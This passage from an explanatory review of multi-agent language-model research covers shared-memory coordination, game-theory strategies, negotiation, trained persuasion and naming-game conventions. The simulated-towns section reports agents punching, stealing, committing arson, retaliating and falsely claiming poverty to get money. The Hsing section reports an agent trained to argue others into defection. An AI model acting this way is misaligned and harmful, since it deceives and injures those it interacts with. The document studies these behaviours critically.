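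Answers can get worse after discussion, as they did in ChatEval, another of the procedures. Fu and colleagues compared the first agent's answer with the group's final answer on 371 grade-school mathematics problems. Six answers changed from wrong to right and 36 from right to wrong. Part of the damage may come from how the procedure assembled its final answer, because in at least one case the right answer was still in the agents' responses but disappeared before the final output. Peer pressure may also have contributed, as it seems to have misled some of the gpt-3.5-turbo agents in *AgentVerse*.

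None of these comparisons isolates shared errors. A direct test would have two models check the same set of right and wrong answers, one a copy of the model that produced them and the other a different model of similar ability, then count how many right answers and how many wrong answers each model flags.

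## Changing strategy when new information arrives

Finding an error helps a group only if someone then acts differently. Researchers can test whether an agent adapts by replaying a conversation with one piece of information changed and checking whether the agent's behaviour shifts in the direction the information warrants. Agents can react without adapting, as the oscillating groups in Riedl's guessing game did when they reacted to every hint and still overshot.

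Three other processes can look like adaptation. An agent's behaviour may *drift* as a conversation gets longer, whatever the messages contain. It may *imitate* recent messages. Or it may have a *fixed habit* that happens to suit the new situation.

Suppose an agent has to choose between suppliers A and B. A researcher inserts one of four messages into the conversation and counts how often the agent then chooses B. With invented numbers:

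| Agent | "A has doubled its price" | "B has doubled its price" | An unrelated message | "I'm going with B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapts to prices | 90% | 5% | 30% | 35% |
| Drifts towards B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Imitates the last message | 30% | 30% | 30% | 90% |
| Always prefers B | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The first column alone is misleading because it makes the agent with the fixed habit appear to adapt best. Drift and habit both give flat rows, but also running the test earlier in the conversation distinguishes them, because a drifting agent would have chosen B less often then.

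### A store that agents do not know they share

Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) ran a clean test of this kind in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*. Four agents each received a short arithmetic task and a place to store notes. Two of the tasks were halves of one problem. One agent had to add up the digits of 861298, another had to do the same for 659838, and both had to report the product of the two sums, $34 \times 39 = 1326$. Neither agent saw the other's number. The prompts described the store as part of the agent's own workspace, but all four agents shared it.

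With GPT-6-Astra, both partners submitted the right answer in 48 of 50 runs. Typically each saved its own sum, found the other's in the store and multiplied the two. An extension of the experiment compared shared stores with private ones, keeping the prompts and commands identical. Success fell from 49 of 50 runs with shared stores to 0 with private ones, and from 47 to 0 in a second version of the software that another researcher built independently. The private stores lacked only the partner's number, so the correct answers depended on it.

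The agents sometimes rejected information they found. In one run, an agent with a self-contained task saved its answer, 52. When it looked the answer up, it found 77, because another agent had saved a different result under the same name. It noted that the stored value was incorrect and submitted 52.

The prompt also told agents to "check your workspace again before submitting". Without this clause, GPT-6-Astra agents read another agent's entry in only 1 of 50 runs, down from 50 of 50. They looked at the store once at the start, when it was empty, and did not go back. They could presumably still have used the information if they had seen it. Including or omitting an ordinary instruction about workspaces can therefore change whether an agent looks adaptive, even if the instruction doesn't mention other agents.

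Some other models failed at an earlier step, because their agents never wrote down an intermediate result. Where an entry was visible, an agent read it in 493 of 501 runs, but reading did not always lead to a correct answer. GPT-5-nano agents read someone else's entry in 45 of 49 runs, but both partners answered correctly in only 15. Some of the entries they read were irrelevant. Similarly, in most of their responses to the crashed agent, El Kandoussi's groups noted its absence without taking over any work.

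### Strategies written as code

A researcher can change one message in a conversation but can't test every possible conversation. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by having models commit to a strategy in advance. Each model described its strategy for a game in words, then translated it into a Python program. The researchers could then run the program on every possible game history.

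They used three games in which each player repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate:

- In the *public goods game*, a contribution costs one unit. The game doubles all contributions and divides the total equally, including among players who gave nothing.
- In the *collective risk game*, everyone receives two units if at least half the players contribute. Anyone who doesn't contribute keeps one unit as well.
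- In the *common resource game*, players take a little or a lot from a stock that regrows, and taking too much can destroy it.

After each round, a player learns how many opponents cooperated, but not which ones. With three opponents there are four possible counts, so a seven-round game gives

$$1 + 4 + 4^2 + \dots + 4^6 = 5461$$

situations in which a strategy must choose. Some of the programs draw random numbers, so Willis and colleagues ran each situation 30 times and recorded how often the program cooperated.

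They collected 9,216 strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Half the prompts asked for a group-minded strategy, with words such as "altruistic", and half for a self-interested one. These are the average rates of cooperation, with the group-minded strategies first:

| Model | Public goods | Collective risk | Common resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68%, 8% | 79%, 19% | 51%, 28% |
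| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39%, 14% | 70%, 22% | 33%, 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67%, 9% | 91%, 24% | 67%, 15% |

These averages mostly reflect how strategies behave at the end of a game, because 4,096 of the 5,461 situations belong to the seventh and last round. The self-interested strategies almost always defect in that round because no later round remains in which others could reward them. Gemini's group-minded strategies often do the same in the public goods and common resource games, which probably explains part of their low scores. A strategy can follow a fixed rule of defecting in the last round without using any information about the other players.

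The programs themselves show the responses to other players more directly. For each set of strategies, Willis and colleagues published the one closest to the average. For Claude in a four-player public goods game, the published programs cooperate with these probabilities in the middle rounds:

| Opponents who cooperated last round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-minded strategy | 25% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
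| Self-interested strategy | 0% | 0% | 25% | 50% |

Both programs cooperate more when others have cooperated, so both are *conditional cooperators*. The typical self-interested GPT program also responds to its opponents, but if fewer than half of them cooperate in two consecutive rounds, it defects for the rest of the game, even if they all cooperate from then on.

Whether a change of strategy suits the new information depends on the agent's goal. In the public goods game, a contribution costs one unit and returns two to the group, so it raises the group's total no matter what the others do. An agent that wants to raise that total has no immediate reason to stop contributing when others stop. Stopping makes sense for it only to pressure the others or protect itself.

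The collective risk game requires a different response. Two of the four players must contribute, so a player's contribution makes a difference only if exactly one other player contributes. Any further contribution is wasted. More of the strategies in this game contributed when their opponents had not, a sensible adjustment. But the group-minded strategies still contributed too often, and groups did best when only about half their members had such a strategy.

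In the common resource game, the programs mostly responded to the remaining stock rather than to the other players, which seems reasonable because the stock already reflects what everyone has taken. Claude's self-interested strategies took a lot at first and held back more in later rounds, when the stock was likely to be running out.

Across all the strategies, the largest dimension of variation explained 61% of the differences and roughly corresponded to how much a strategy cooperated overall. The second explained only 9% and captured how a strategy responded to its opponents' cooperation. The prompt also asked for an "adaptive" strategy, so the responses were not spontaneous. The method shows which responses models write into a plan when asked for one, but not whether an agent in a conversation would notice the same facts or stick to its plan.

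### Offers and outcomes in negotiation

In a negotiation, each offer is evidence of what the other side wants. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) had six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 mini, bargain with one another. In the main game, a seller knows the lowest price it can accept without a loss, a buyer knows the most it is willing to pay, and the seller speaks first.

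The models did not settle on a common way of bargaining. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents as both a buyer and a seller. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the second-best seller but a poor buyer, and GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles.

To see how opening offers affected outcomes, Ríos and colleagues ran 100 games in which each model played against a copy of itself. The seller's cost $v_s$ varied between 20 and 40, and the buyer's limit $v_b$ between 60 and 80. They rescaled each price $p$ to its position between the two:

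$$\tilde{p} = \frac{p - v_s}{v_b - v_s}.$$

The rescaled opening offer strongly predicted the rescaled final price, with a rank correlation of 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ríos and colleagues interpret this as *anchoring*, a bias in which the first number has too much influence on the result.

The correlation alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rescaling can produce it. Suppose every seller opens at 60 and every game ends at 50. With a cost of 20 and a limit of 60, the rescaled opening and final prices are 1 and 0.75. With a cost of 40 and a limit of 80, they are 0.5 and 0.25. The rescaled prices are correlated across games even though the actual prices are the same in every game.

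Ríos and colleagues also found that final prices were generally close to the opening offers, which suggests that sellers conceded little. Many sellers opened at the round number 50 whatever their costs, which suggests that they paid little attention to their exact costs. But a price of 50 was profitable for both sides in every game and split the gain equally on average, so a buyer who accepted it quickly may have been making a good decision. To show that opening offers anchored the final prices, a researcher would have to change the opening offer, keep the seller's cost and the buyer's limit the same, and replay the rest of the negotiation.

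The best hint about whether the agents failed to use what they learned about each other comes from games in which the researchers widened the gap between the seller's cost and the buyer's limit from 10 to 90. Sellers earned more than buyers when the gap was small, but buyers earned more once it passed about 50 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 65 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The sellers may have failed to discover how much more the buyer would pay. However, buyers have good reason to hide their limit, so the sellers may never have had the information they seem to have ignored.

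Results from the *ultimatum game* are similarly ambiguous. One agent proposes how to divide a sum, and both get nothing if they can't agree. As the proposer against GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 83.35 units on average. If GPT-4.1 mini had refused, the proposer would have lost far more than GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1 mini may have failed to account for this, or it may have accounted for it and still accepted a small share over nothing. Telling the responder in half the games that the proposer had backed down before would help separate these explanations.

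### Training against varied partners

Some researchers have tried to train adaptation directly. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes agents trained against varied opponents so that they learn to cooperate and adapt within a game. The agents are recurrent neural networks with 128 hidden units, which choose between two moves and exchange no words. VentureBeat's 2026 report on the paper mistakenly said that a Google team had trained "an LLM agent".

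The game was the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, repeated for 100 rounds. If both players cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. During training, each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple programs with randomly chosen strategies. The agent had to work out its opponent's type from the moves alone.

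Under these conditions, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other. They ended up defecting when Weis and colleagues either removed the simple programs from the training or kept the programs but told each agent whom it was playing.

It may seem odd that more information made things worse. Weis and colleagues explain it in three steps, and they tested each one:

1. An agent that has met many kinds of opponents learns to identify a new one during the game and to choose the best response to it.
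2. A second agent can exploit this flexibility. By rewarding and punishing the first agent's moves, it can push it into cooperating on unfair terms, which game theorists call *extortion*.
3. When two extorting agents meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation, and further training reinforces the result.

An agent that knows its opponent's identity from the start doesn't need to learn from the moves, so nobody can influence it in this way.

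The first step clearly meets the test for adaptation, because the network's weights stay fixed during a game, only the opponent changes, and the agent moves towards the best response to that opponent. The third step is less reliable. With one of the two training methods, pairs of extorting agents began to cooperate but sometimes returned to defecting.

Weis and colleagues suggest the approach should carry over to large language models, which also learn from their context. One of them, Alexander Meulemans, told VentureBeat that developers could train agents against partners with different prompts and weights. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show what happens with a language model, which brings habits from its earlier training and can respond to the wording of a Prisoner's Dilemma as well as to the payoffs.

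### One trained agent among four others

In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to be persistent rather than flexible. They used the *Red-Black Game*, a Prisoner's Dilemma between two teams of five. Before each of the ten rounds, each team's members make recommendations in turn, then vote on whether to cooperate (black) or defect (red).

The researchers had a larger model, Kimi-K2, play 10,000 games and explain its choices. They kept the examples in which it cooperated and argued from the common good regardless of what the opponents had done, and discarded arguments for retaliation. Then they trained Qwen3-14B on the examples they had kept. This taught the agent to ignore its opponents' past behavior, which a conditional cooperator would use to decide whether to cooperate.

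Placing one agent trained to cooperate among four untrained copies of Qwen3-14B raised the cooperation rate from 24.8% to 62.2%. Five agents trained to cooperate did so 95.6% of the time, compared with only 31% for five agents trained on ordinary reasoning problems, so fine-tuning in general did not cause the increase.

To find out whether the arguments mattered, Hsing and colleagues had the trained agents say only how they would vote:

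| | 1 trained agent | 2 trained agents | 3 trained agents | 4 trained agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation with arguments | 62% | 82% | 89% | 98% |
| Cooperation without arguments | 38% | 44% | 50% | 50% |
| Combined payoff without arguments | -31 | -13 | 0 | 0 |

The result for one trained agent supports the paper's conclusion that the effect came mostly from persuasion. The results for three and four trained agents are puzzling, because three agents who vote black are a majority of five, so their team should cooperate in every round, with or without arguments. One would expect a rate of 50% and a combined payoff of exactly zero if one team always cooperated, the other always defected, and the rate was averaged over both. If so, these results may reflect the opposing team's behavior more than that of the silent agents' teammates.

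The untrained agents changed their behaviour because of what they read, but it is doubtful whether this was adaptation. When Hsing and colleagues instead trained an agent to argue for defection and placed it among LLaMA-3.1-8B agents, cooperation fell from 62% to 13%. The payoffs were the same whether the trained agent argued for cooperation or defection, so at most one of these changes can have been the right response to the game. The untrained agents seem to have followed whoever argued persuasively.

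The trained agents' influence partly persisted after they were removed. When ordinary agents replaced the three trained agents in groups that had reached stable cooperation, cooperation fell from 100% to 82.5%. However, the new members could still see the previous round's result, and Hsing and colleagues acknowledge that this history may have sustained the cooperation.

#### Training compared with prompting

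Hsing and colleagues argue that a prompt can specify a goal but cannot teach an agent how to persuade others. Their comparison supports this only for some models. The trained Qwen agent influenced its teammates more than an untrained Qwen or Kimi-K2 agent prompted to cooperate, but Gemini-3.1-Pro with the same kind of prompt did better than the trained agent. Training seems to have given a small model an ability that a stronger model could show when prompted.

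Training can also outweigh a prompt. In a second simulation, 100 agents had to trade sugar and spice to survive, and all of them were prompted to exploit others. The trained agents completed 91.5% of their trades, compared with 21.6% for the untrained ones. This was good for the group, but it also means the trained agents were less responsive to their instructions. The agents trained by Weis and colleagues respond strongly to what the other side does, while those trained by Hsing and colleagues respond very little. Both methods produced cooperation, so a rise in cooperation is not enough to judge whether agents have become more adaptive.

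### A store that decays

In the experiments described so far, new information came from other agents. *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (Jones and Hauert, 2026) instead gave agents a problem with their surroundings. Three agents shared a text store whose contents slowly decayed. As an entry aged, its letters and digits became more likely to turn into random characters, and after about 16 cycles the system deleted it. The agents had no memory of earlier cycles beyond what they found in the store and their message inboxes.

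Jones and Hauert ran ten groups of agents for 100 cycles each, with mixtures of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The agents' system prompt was "You are a curious and creative agent. Explore and play!", and each cycle began with its number and an instruction to continue their work. The groups wrote stories, invented places and kept some names in use for far longer than any single entry could last, so the agents must have kept copying or rewriting them.

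The groups managed the store in three ways. "Accumulators" kept adding to a few long entries. "Writers" created new entries every cycle, with the cycle number in the name, and read them in the next cycle. "Explorers" created hundreds of entries with descriptive names and often never read them.

Jones and Hauert regard these strategies as responses to decay. The *writers* fit this idea best, since only 5–18% of the stored text they read was corrupt. But they often adopted their naming scheme in the first cycle, before anything had decayed, and the prompt supplied the cycle number, so the scheme looks more like a fixed habit that happened to suit the conditions. The *accumulators*, four of the ten groups, kept reading text that was 38–52% corrupt, so it is hard to say they adjusted successfully.

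A control group with a store that doesn't decay would help show whether decay caused the agents to rewrite their notes every cycle. Jones and Hauert did not include one, and they say their design doesn't isolate decay as the cause. They also found that the wording of the prompt affected what the agents did. "Research create play!" tended to start them on project management or imitation academic papers, and without some directive they did little on their own.

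### Five simulated towns

The largest of these experiments tests whether agents behave differently depending on who their neighbours are. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Four of the towns each used a different model for all their agents, and the fifth mixed the four models. The researchers work for Emergence AI, which developed the platform and so has an interest in showing that long simulations reveal what ordinary tests miss.

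This table shows how many agents survived in the single-model towns and what share of actions were punches, thefts or arson:

| Model | Survivors in its own town | Offences in its own town | Offences in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0% | 0.04% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

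Three of the ten agents in the mixed town survived. Akkil and colleagues ran each town "several times" and say the overall pattern was consistent, but they don't say how many runs they did, and all the published figures come from one selected run per town. They warn against ranking the models on this basis.

The set-up encouraged much of the conflict. The rules prohibited violence, theft and arson, but the harness provided a tool for each. The prompt listed punching and intimidation among the ways to restore an agent's "influence", but added that physical violence was criminal. The conflict mediator's role began "You manufacture productive conflict" and recommended physical confrontations. The intelligence specialist's role included the advice "Take what you can". The description of the arson tool reserved it for characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". According to Akkil and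 colleagues, the tools were there to create moral dilemmas. All the towns had the same rules, roles and tools, so these can't by themselves explain why the single-model towns differed. They do make it misleading to call the violence unprompted.

Akkil and colleagues use the term *normative drift* for their finding that agents behaved differently in the mixed town. The Grok agents changed the most. Their rate of offences fell by about 90%, which the researchers attribute to their being surrounded by a peaceful majority. But elsewhere in the paper, the researchers praise two Claude agents for doing research amid a "high-violation majority". The first description fits the data better, since two Gemini agents committed 91% of the town's offences.

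The Grok comparison has two further problems. The Grok town lasted only four days, so its rate covers only a town's opening phase, while the mixed town's rate covers up to 15 days. The models also held different roles. In the Grok town, the first fights involved the intelligence specialist, the conflict mediator and the resource strategist. In the mixed town, a Grok agent was the intelligence specialist, but Gemini agents held the other two roles. Running the mixed town many times with the models rotated through the roles, and comparing only the first four days, would show how much of the drop comes from the neighbours.

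For Claude, the claim rests on one agent, Kade, which committed no offences in 1,826 actions in the Claude town and three in 4,122 in the mixed town. At the mixed town's rate, Kade would commit about 1.3 offences in 1,826 actions, and would commit none by chance about a quarter of the time. The circumstances are more informative than the rate. A Gemini agent, Flora, had burned down Kade's home and twice set fire to the library. Kade then threatened Flora, listed the fires and stole from Flora twice. Because Kade responded to particular events and targeted the agent responsible, its behaviour looks more like adaptation (or retaliation) than drift. Rerunning the town from the day before the fires, with and without them, would test this.

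If anything, the Claude agents appeared more honest in the mixed town. An audit confirmed 18 cases in the Claude town in which agents asked for money while falsely claiming to have none, and no deception by the two Claude agents in the mixed town. But the 18 cases came from a handful of episodes, because the audit counted each claim once for every agent who received it. The Claude town also had ten Claude agents and the mixed town only two, so the difference could easily be chance.

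## Shared conventions, group size and the influence of training data

The simulated towns exposed agents to so many influences that it is hard to tell which ones changed an agent's behaviour. Other researchers have reduced the interaction to one word per turn. This makes it possible to work out by hand how individual choices add up to a group pattern, and to investigate which part of the pattern comes from the models' training.

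### The naming game

A *convention* is an arbitrary habit that a whole group shares, such as shaking hands rather than bowing. Scientists have long used the *naming game* to study how conventions arise with nobody in charge. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, played it with language model agents, usually 24 copies of one model:

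1. The harness picks two agents at random.
2. It gives each agent the rules, its memory and a list of permitted names in random order. The list usually had ten letters, and in the simplest version only Q and M.
3. Both agents choose a name at the same time. If the names match, each agent gains 100 points, and if not, each loses 50.
4. The harness adds both names and the result to each agent's memory, which holds only the last five interactions.
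5. The harness picks another random pair.

Each agent sees only its own games. The full prompt, published in the supplement to the preprint *The Dynamics of Social Conventions in LLM populations* (2024), doesn't mention a population. It describes a game of 100 rounds with "Player 2", although Player 2 is usually a different agent each time. The points reward an agent for matching its partner, but the prompt contains no instruction to reach agreement across the group.

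Ashery and colleagues also measured how Llama 3.1 70B chooses after each short history, so we can trace a small game. The choices below are invented, but each is the likely one, and the percentages are the measured probabilities of making it:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: 1 meets 2, 3 meets 4 | Q | M | M | M |
| Round 2: 1 meets 3, 2 meets 4 | M (95%) | Q (99.5%) | M (99%) | M (99%) |
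| Round 3: 1 meets 4, 2 meets 3 | M (100%) | M (85%) | M (99.9%) | Q (84%) |

In round 2, every agent repeats the name its last partner used. Agents 1 and 2 failed to match in round 1, so both switch names, while agents 3 and 4 matched and stay with M. By round 3, agent 4 has succeeded once with M and failed once when its partner used Q, and it probably tries Q.

Copying alone would never bring the group to agreement. If one agent says Q, the other says M and each then adopts the other's name, the group has as many Qs as before. The measured probabilities show that the agents also favor M, so M keeps its lead while Q loses part of any lead it gets. In round 3 of this game, M is the leading name, and about 3.0 of the four agents are expected to choose it. If Q and M are exchanged throughout the game, so that Q leads by three to one, the expected number choosing Q in round 3 is only 2.5. Agent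 2, for instance, returns to the leading name 85% of the time if that name is M but 45% if it is Q.

### A bias that first choices don't show

Populations of all four models converged on a single name. With ten letters to choose from, they converged by about the fifteenth round, except Llama 2, which took longer. Llama 3 70B also converged in populations of 200, and with the whole alphabet available.

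The winning names were not random. With the whole alphabet, the Llama 3 groups always settled on A, which is unsurprising because single agents strongly preferred A from the start. The two-letter games are more interesting, because the agents had no detectable preference when their memories were empty:

| Model | First choices that were M | Groups that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
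|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

(The published count for Llama 2 seems to contain a misprint. The 50.1% assumes 10,000 choices, the number the paper gives for this model.)

A small preference that the tests missed could explain some of this, since groups can magnify small preferences. It can't explain the result for Llama 3 70B, whose agents slightly preferred Q at first but whose groups all ended on M.

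Ashery and colleagues say the group bias appeared in all four models. Claude's groups split 26 to 14, which is weak evidence because a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. Llama 3 70B's groups split 24 to 16 when the letters were F and J, which a fair coin would match or exceed about 27% of the time. The bias is clear for the three Llama models with Q and M, but it doesn't seem to be universal.

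The description "absent in single agents" also needs a qualification. The preference is absent from an agent's first choice, but a single agent shows it when given the right history, which in a group comes from the group itself. Ashery and colleagues explained the preference by giving single agents such histories.

### Committed minorities

The last two columns of the table come from a second experiment, in which every agent started with a memory full of successful games using the same name. The researchers then made some agents always use the other name and looked for the smallest number of these agents that could convert everyone else.

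The thresholds ranged from one agent in 48 (2%) to 16 in 24 (67%), so the committed group was not always a minority. Overturning M took more committed agents than overturning Q in all three Llama models. The numbers were equal for Claude, which fits the weak evidence that its groups preferred M. In the Llama 3.1 populations, a consensus on Q collapsed and the agents moved to M without any agent promoting it.

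These figures don't support a precise ranking of the models, because the Llama 3 70B test used a larger population, a memory of three interactions instead of five, only three runs per condition and a different time limit. Still, a model can clearly be easy to sway from one convention and hard to sway from another, so language models probably don't have a single "tipping point". Earlier experiments with people supported a threshold of about 25%.

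### Does the code force agreement?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised two objections, one of which concerns the code. In the classic naming game, each player keeps a list of known names, and after a match both players delete every name except the one that worked. Barrie and Törnberg write that the file NG_module.py contains this pruning rule, so a successful name is mechanically more likely to succeed again. If so, the agents' later choices are trivial.

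The pruning rule exists, but it appears to belong to a theoretical model that Ashery and colleagues compared with their agents. That model contains no language models, and their supplement describes pruning only for it. According to the notes in cjbarrie's *AI-norms*, the critics' copy of the code, NG_module.py is one of two scripts that generate the theoretical data, and a separate script runs the language model agents. The agents' prompt includes the list of names at every turn.

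The results also suggest that pruning did not limit the agents' options. The Llama 3.1 populations started with only Q and switched to M, which would have been impossible if pruning had limited those options.

Oddly, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) don't make this argument in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They call the update rule "an integral part of this paradigm" and defend it, which reads as if they had applied it to the agents. They also make a good argument that success within pairs can obstruct agreement across the group, because different pairs may succeed with different names.

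A later paper, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), removes most of the remaining doubt. It gives the memory rule as a formula, in which a new interaction replaces only the oldest one once the memory is full. Both names remain available, and nearly all the populations still converge.

### Do the models already know the game?

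The second objection is about *data contamination*, which occurs when a model's training data includes the experiment or its expected result. Researchers have published on coordination games for decades, so a model might recognise the set-up and reproduce behaviour described in its training data.

Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models, ten times each. They asked whether it resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer predicted that everyone would converge. They say the 14 include the models from the original paper, but of those, their list has only Llama 3 70B and a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It omits Llama 3.1 70B, which produced some of the most striking results.

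An agent may also recognise a game when asked without using that knowledge during play. In the original experiment, the agents had to name their choice before giving a reason, and the listed six-token limit left no room for the reason.

Flint Ashery and colleagues replied with several arguments, some stronger than others. They asked models whether they were facing one player or a population, and every answer was one player. This makes it unlikely that the agents were reproducing an account of populations from their training data. They also pointed out that if agents kept their first successful name, as GPT-4.1 recommended, the group would get stuck with several names. Switching after each failure wouldn't help either, because with only two names, each agent would take its partner's name and the two would simply swap.

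A remembered rule of thumb could explain why committed minorities can reverse a group's choice of name. Flint Ashery and colleagues argue that agents which had simply recognised the game would keep the winning name, so no minority could convert them. The reversals do rule out agents that follow a fixed script. But if agents copy their last partner, even one committed agent would eventually convert everybody, because it passes its name on and never accepts another.

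The best evidence that the models were not repeating a published result is their choice of name. Llama 3.1 could not have learned from publications on coordination games that M beats Q, and Claude could not have learned from them to be nearly indifferent. Training may well have given the models associations with these letters, but that is different from having read the experiment's result.

The reply thus answers the claim that the models were reproducing a known group outcome. It does not show where each agent's habit of responding to success and failure comes from, and Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that prior knowledge may play a part. The source of that habit matters little to whether the agreement is emergent, because the agreement depends on the agents interacting and no instruction prescribes it. But a model that learned from descriptions of human coordination is poor evidence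 that the process by which people develop conventions arises independently in AI agents.

### Separating recall from interaction

To distinguish remembered answers from responses to actual partners, researchers can change the game so that the two lead to different results. The simplest change is to use meaningless labels. Ashery and colleagues replaced the letters with random six-character strings, kept only pairs between which the model had no initial preference, and still found biased agreement in Llama 3 70B. Associations with particular letters are therefore a less likely explanation. Barrie and Törnberg correctly object that a model can recognise the structure of a game whatever the labels are.

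A related test used Llama 3.1 70B before instruction tuning. This base model had no clear preference between "XtmT2C" and "hsa1P6" at first, but after one interaction it chose the second string 63% of the time, averaged over the four possible histories. It was much less responsive than the tuned model. After a success with the first string it repeated it only 47% of the time, compared with about 99% for the tuned model after a success with either letter. So whatever the base model had read about coordination games, this was not enough to make it play like an expert on them. (The labels differed from those in the main test, and base models often handle instructions badly, so the comparison is only suggestive.)

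*Altered payoffs* can test the effect of a game's structure as well as its labels. Flint and colleagues made the reward and the penalty equal in size and found similar dynamics, but their game still rewarded coordination. A harder test would reward agents for choosing different names while keeping the rest of the wording. Agents responding to the payoffs would then keep both names in use, while agents repeating from their training data that such games end in agreement would still converge and lose points.

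Barrie and Törnberg suggest using a game with no published counterpart, but say the researcher would then need a new and correct theory of human behaviour to compare the agents with. Such a theory is needed only to show that agents resemble people. To test for interaction, it is enough to invent rules with several equally good outcomes, record how one agent responds to every short history, predict the group's outcome from these responses, and then run the group to check the prediction.

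Comparing agents' first choices with group outcomes shows whether history matters, but not whether the history has to come from live partners. A researcher could test this by giving agents the recorded histories of a group that settled on the name they don't usually choose. If the agents chose that name, the partners' recorded choices would be determining the result, whereas if they kept choosing their usual name, the model's own preference would be.

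### When a larger group chooses differently

Flint and colleagues measured first choices and group outcomes across many group sizes. Running thousands of agents through a language model would be very expensive, so they exploited the short memory. With two words and up to five remembered interactions, an agent can have only

$$1 + 4 + 4^2 + 4^3 + 4^4 + 4^5 = 1365$$

different memories. The researchers extracted the model's probability of choosing each word for every one of them, then simulated agents that drew from this table. The simulations closely matched groups that called the models directly.

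They used Phi-4, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B from the Qwen family and Llama 3.1 70B, with eleven pairs of socially loaded words. In groups of 24, interaction did three things:

- It *amplified* preferences. With "American" and "Mexican", groups of Llama agents chose the word that single agents already favoured, but more reliably.
- It *created* preferences. With "White" and "African", single GPT-4o agents were neutral, but their groups favoured "African".
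- It *reversed* preferences. With "straight" and "gay", single Llama agents preferred "straight", but their groups settled on "gay".

The direction depended on the model. When the options were "her" and "his", the Qwen and Phi groups converged on "her" and the GPT and Llama groups on "his", although the single agents' preferences were nearly identical. The paper calls these effects "collective misalignment", meaning only that the group's choice departs from its members' initial preferences, not that it violates anyone's values.

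Group size strongly affected which convention a group settled on. For GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" was 60% with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and practically 100% with 1,000. The outcome became certain at two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", but at about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White". Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more, so a test with two or three agents would have given the wrong prediction for larger groups.

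Chance explains much of this pattern. If $N$ agents choose between two words at random, the share choosing one of them typically differs from 50% by about $50/\sqrt{N}$ percentage points, which is 16 points for ten agents and half a point for 10,000. A small group can therefore settle on whichever word gets ahead first, before the agents have built up much memory, and its outcome mostly reflects their first preferences. In a large group, the early lead is tiny and agreement takes longer. The agents' responses to their accumulated memories then have time to determine the outcome, and these responses can favour a different word.

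For an infinitely large population, luck drops out entirely. If $x_k$ is the share of agents with memory $k$, then

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = -x_k + \sum_{i,j} x_i x_j P_k(i,j),$$

where $P_k(i,j)$ is the probability that an agent with memory $i$ ends up with memory $k$ after meeting an agent with memory $j$. The first term counts agents that leave memory $k$ and the sum counts those that arrive. Unanimous use of either word is a resting point of this equation. Flint and colleagues found that for most combinations of model and words, either only the favoured word's resting point is stable or both are. When both are stable, a population that starts with empty memories still ends up at the favoured word.

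Large Llama populations increasingly failed to settle on either word for "old" and "young" and for "less" and "more". With "less" and "more", agreement on either word is unstable, so the population keeps using both. These results are exceptions to the summary by NERDS (2026), one author's research group, that larger populations become more predictable for every model and word pair.

The results come from groups of identical agents in which any agent can meet any other. In a variant where the agents also exchanged short justifications, groups still developed biases that grew with group size, but Flint and colleagues say reversal needs further testing in that variant.

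### A thousand agents that agree

*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, August 2026) reports on an experiment in which agents got no reward for agreeing. The study first appeared as a preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), and was later published in a journal as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.

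Half the agents start with the opinion "k" and half with the opinion "z". The harness picks an agent at random and shows it every other agent's current letter, listed under random names. In the prompt, the other agents are "all your friends", and the agent must reply with "the opinion you want to support". The harness records the answer and picks another agent. The agents have no memory and don't see their own previous opinion. The harness randomly swaps the two labels during the run to cancel any preference for a letter.

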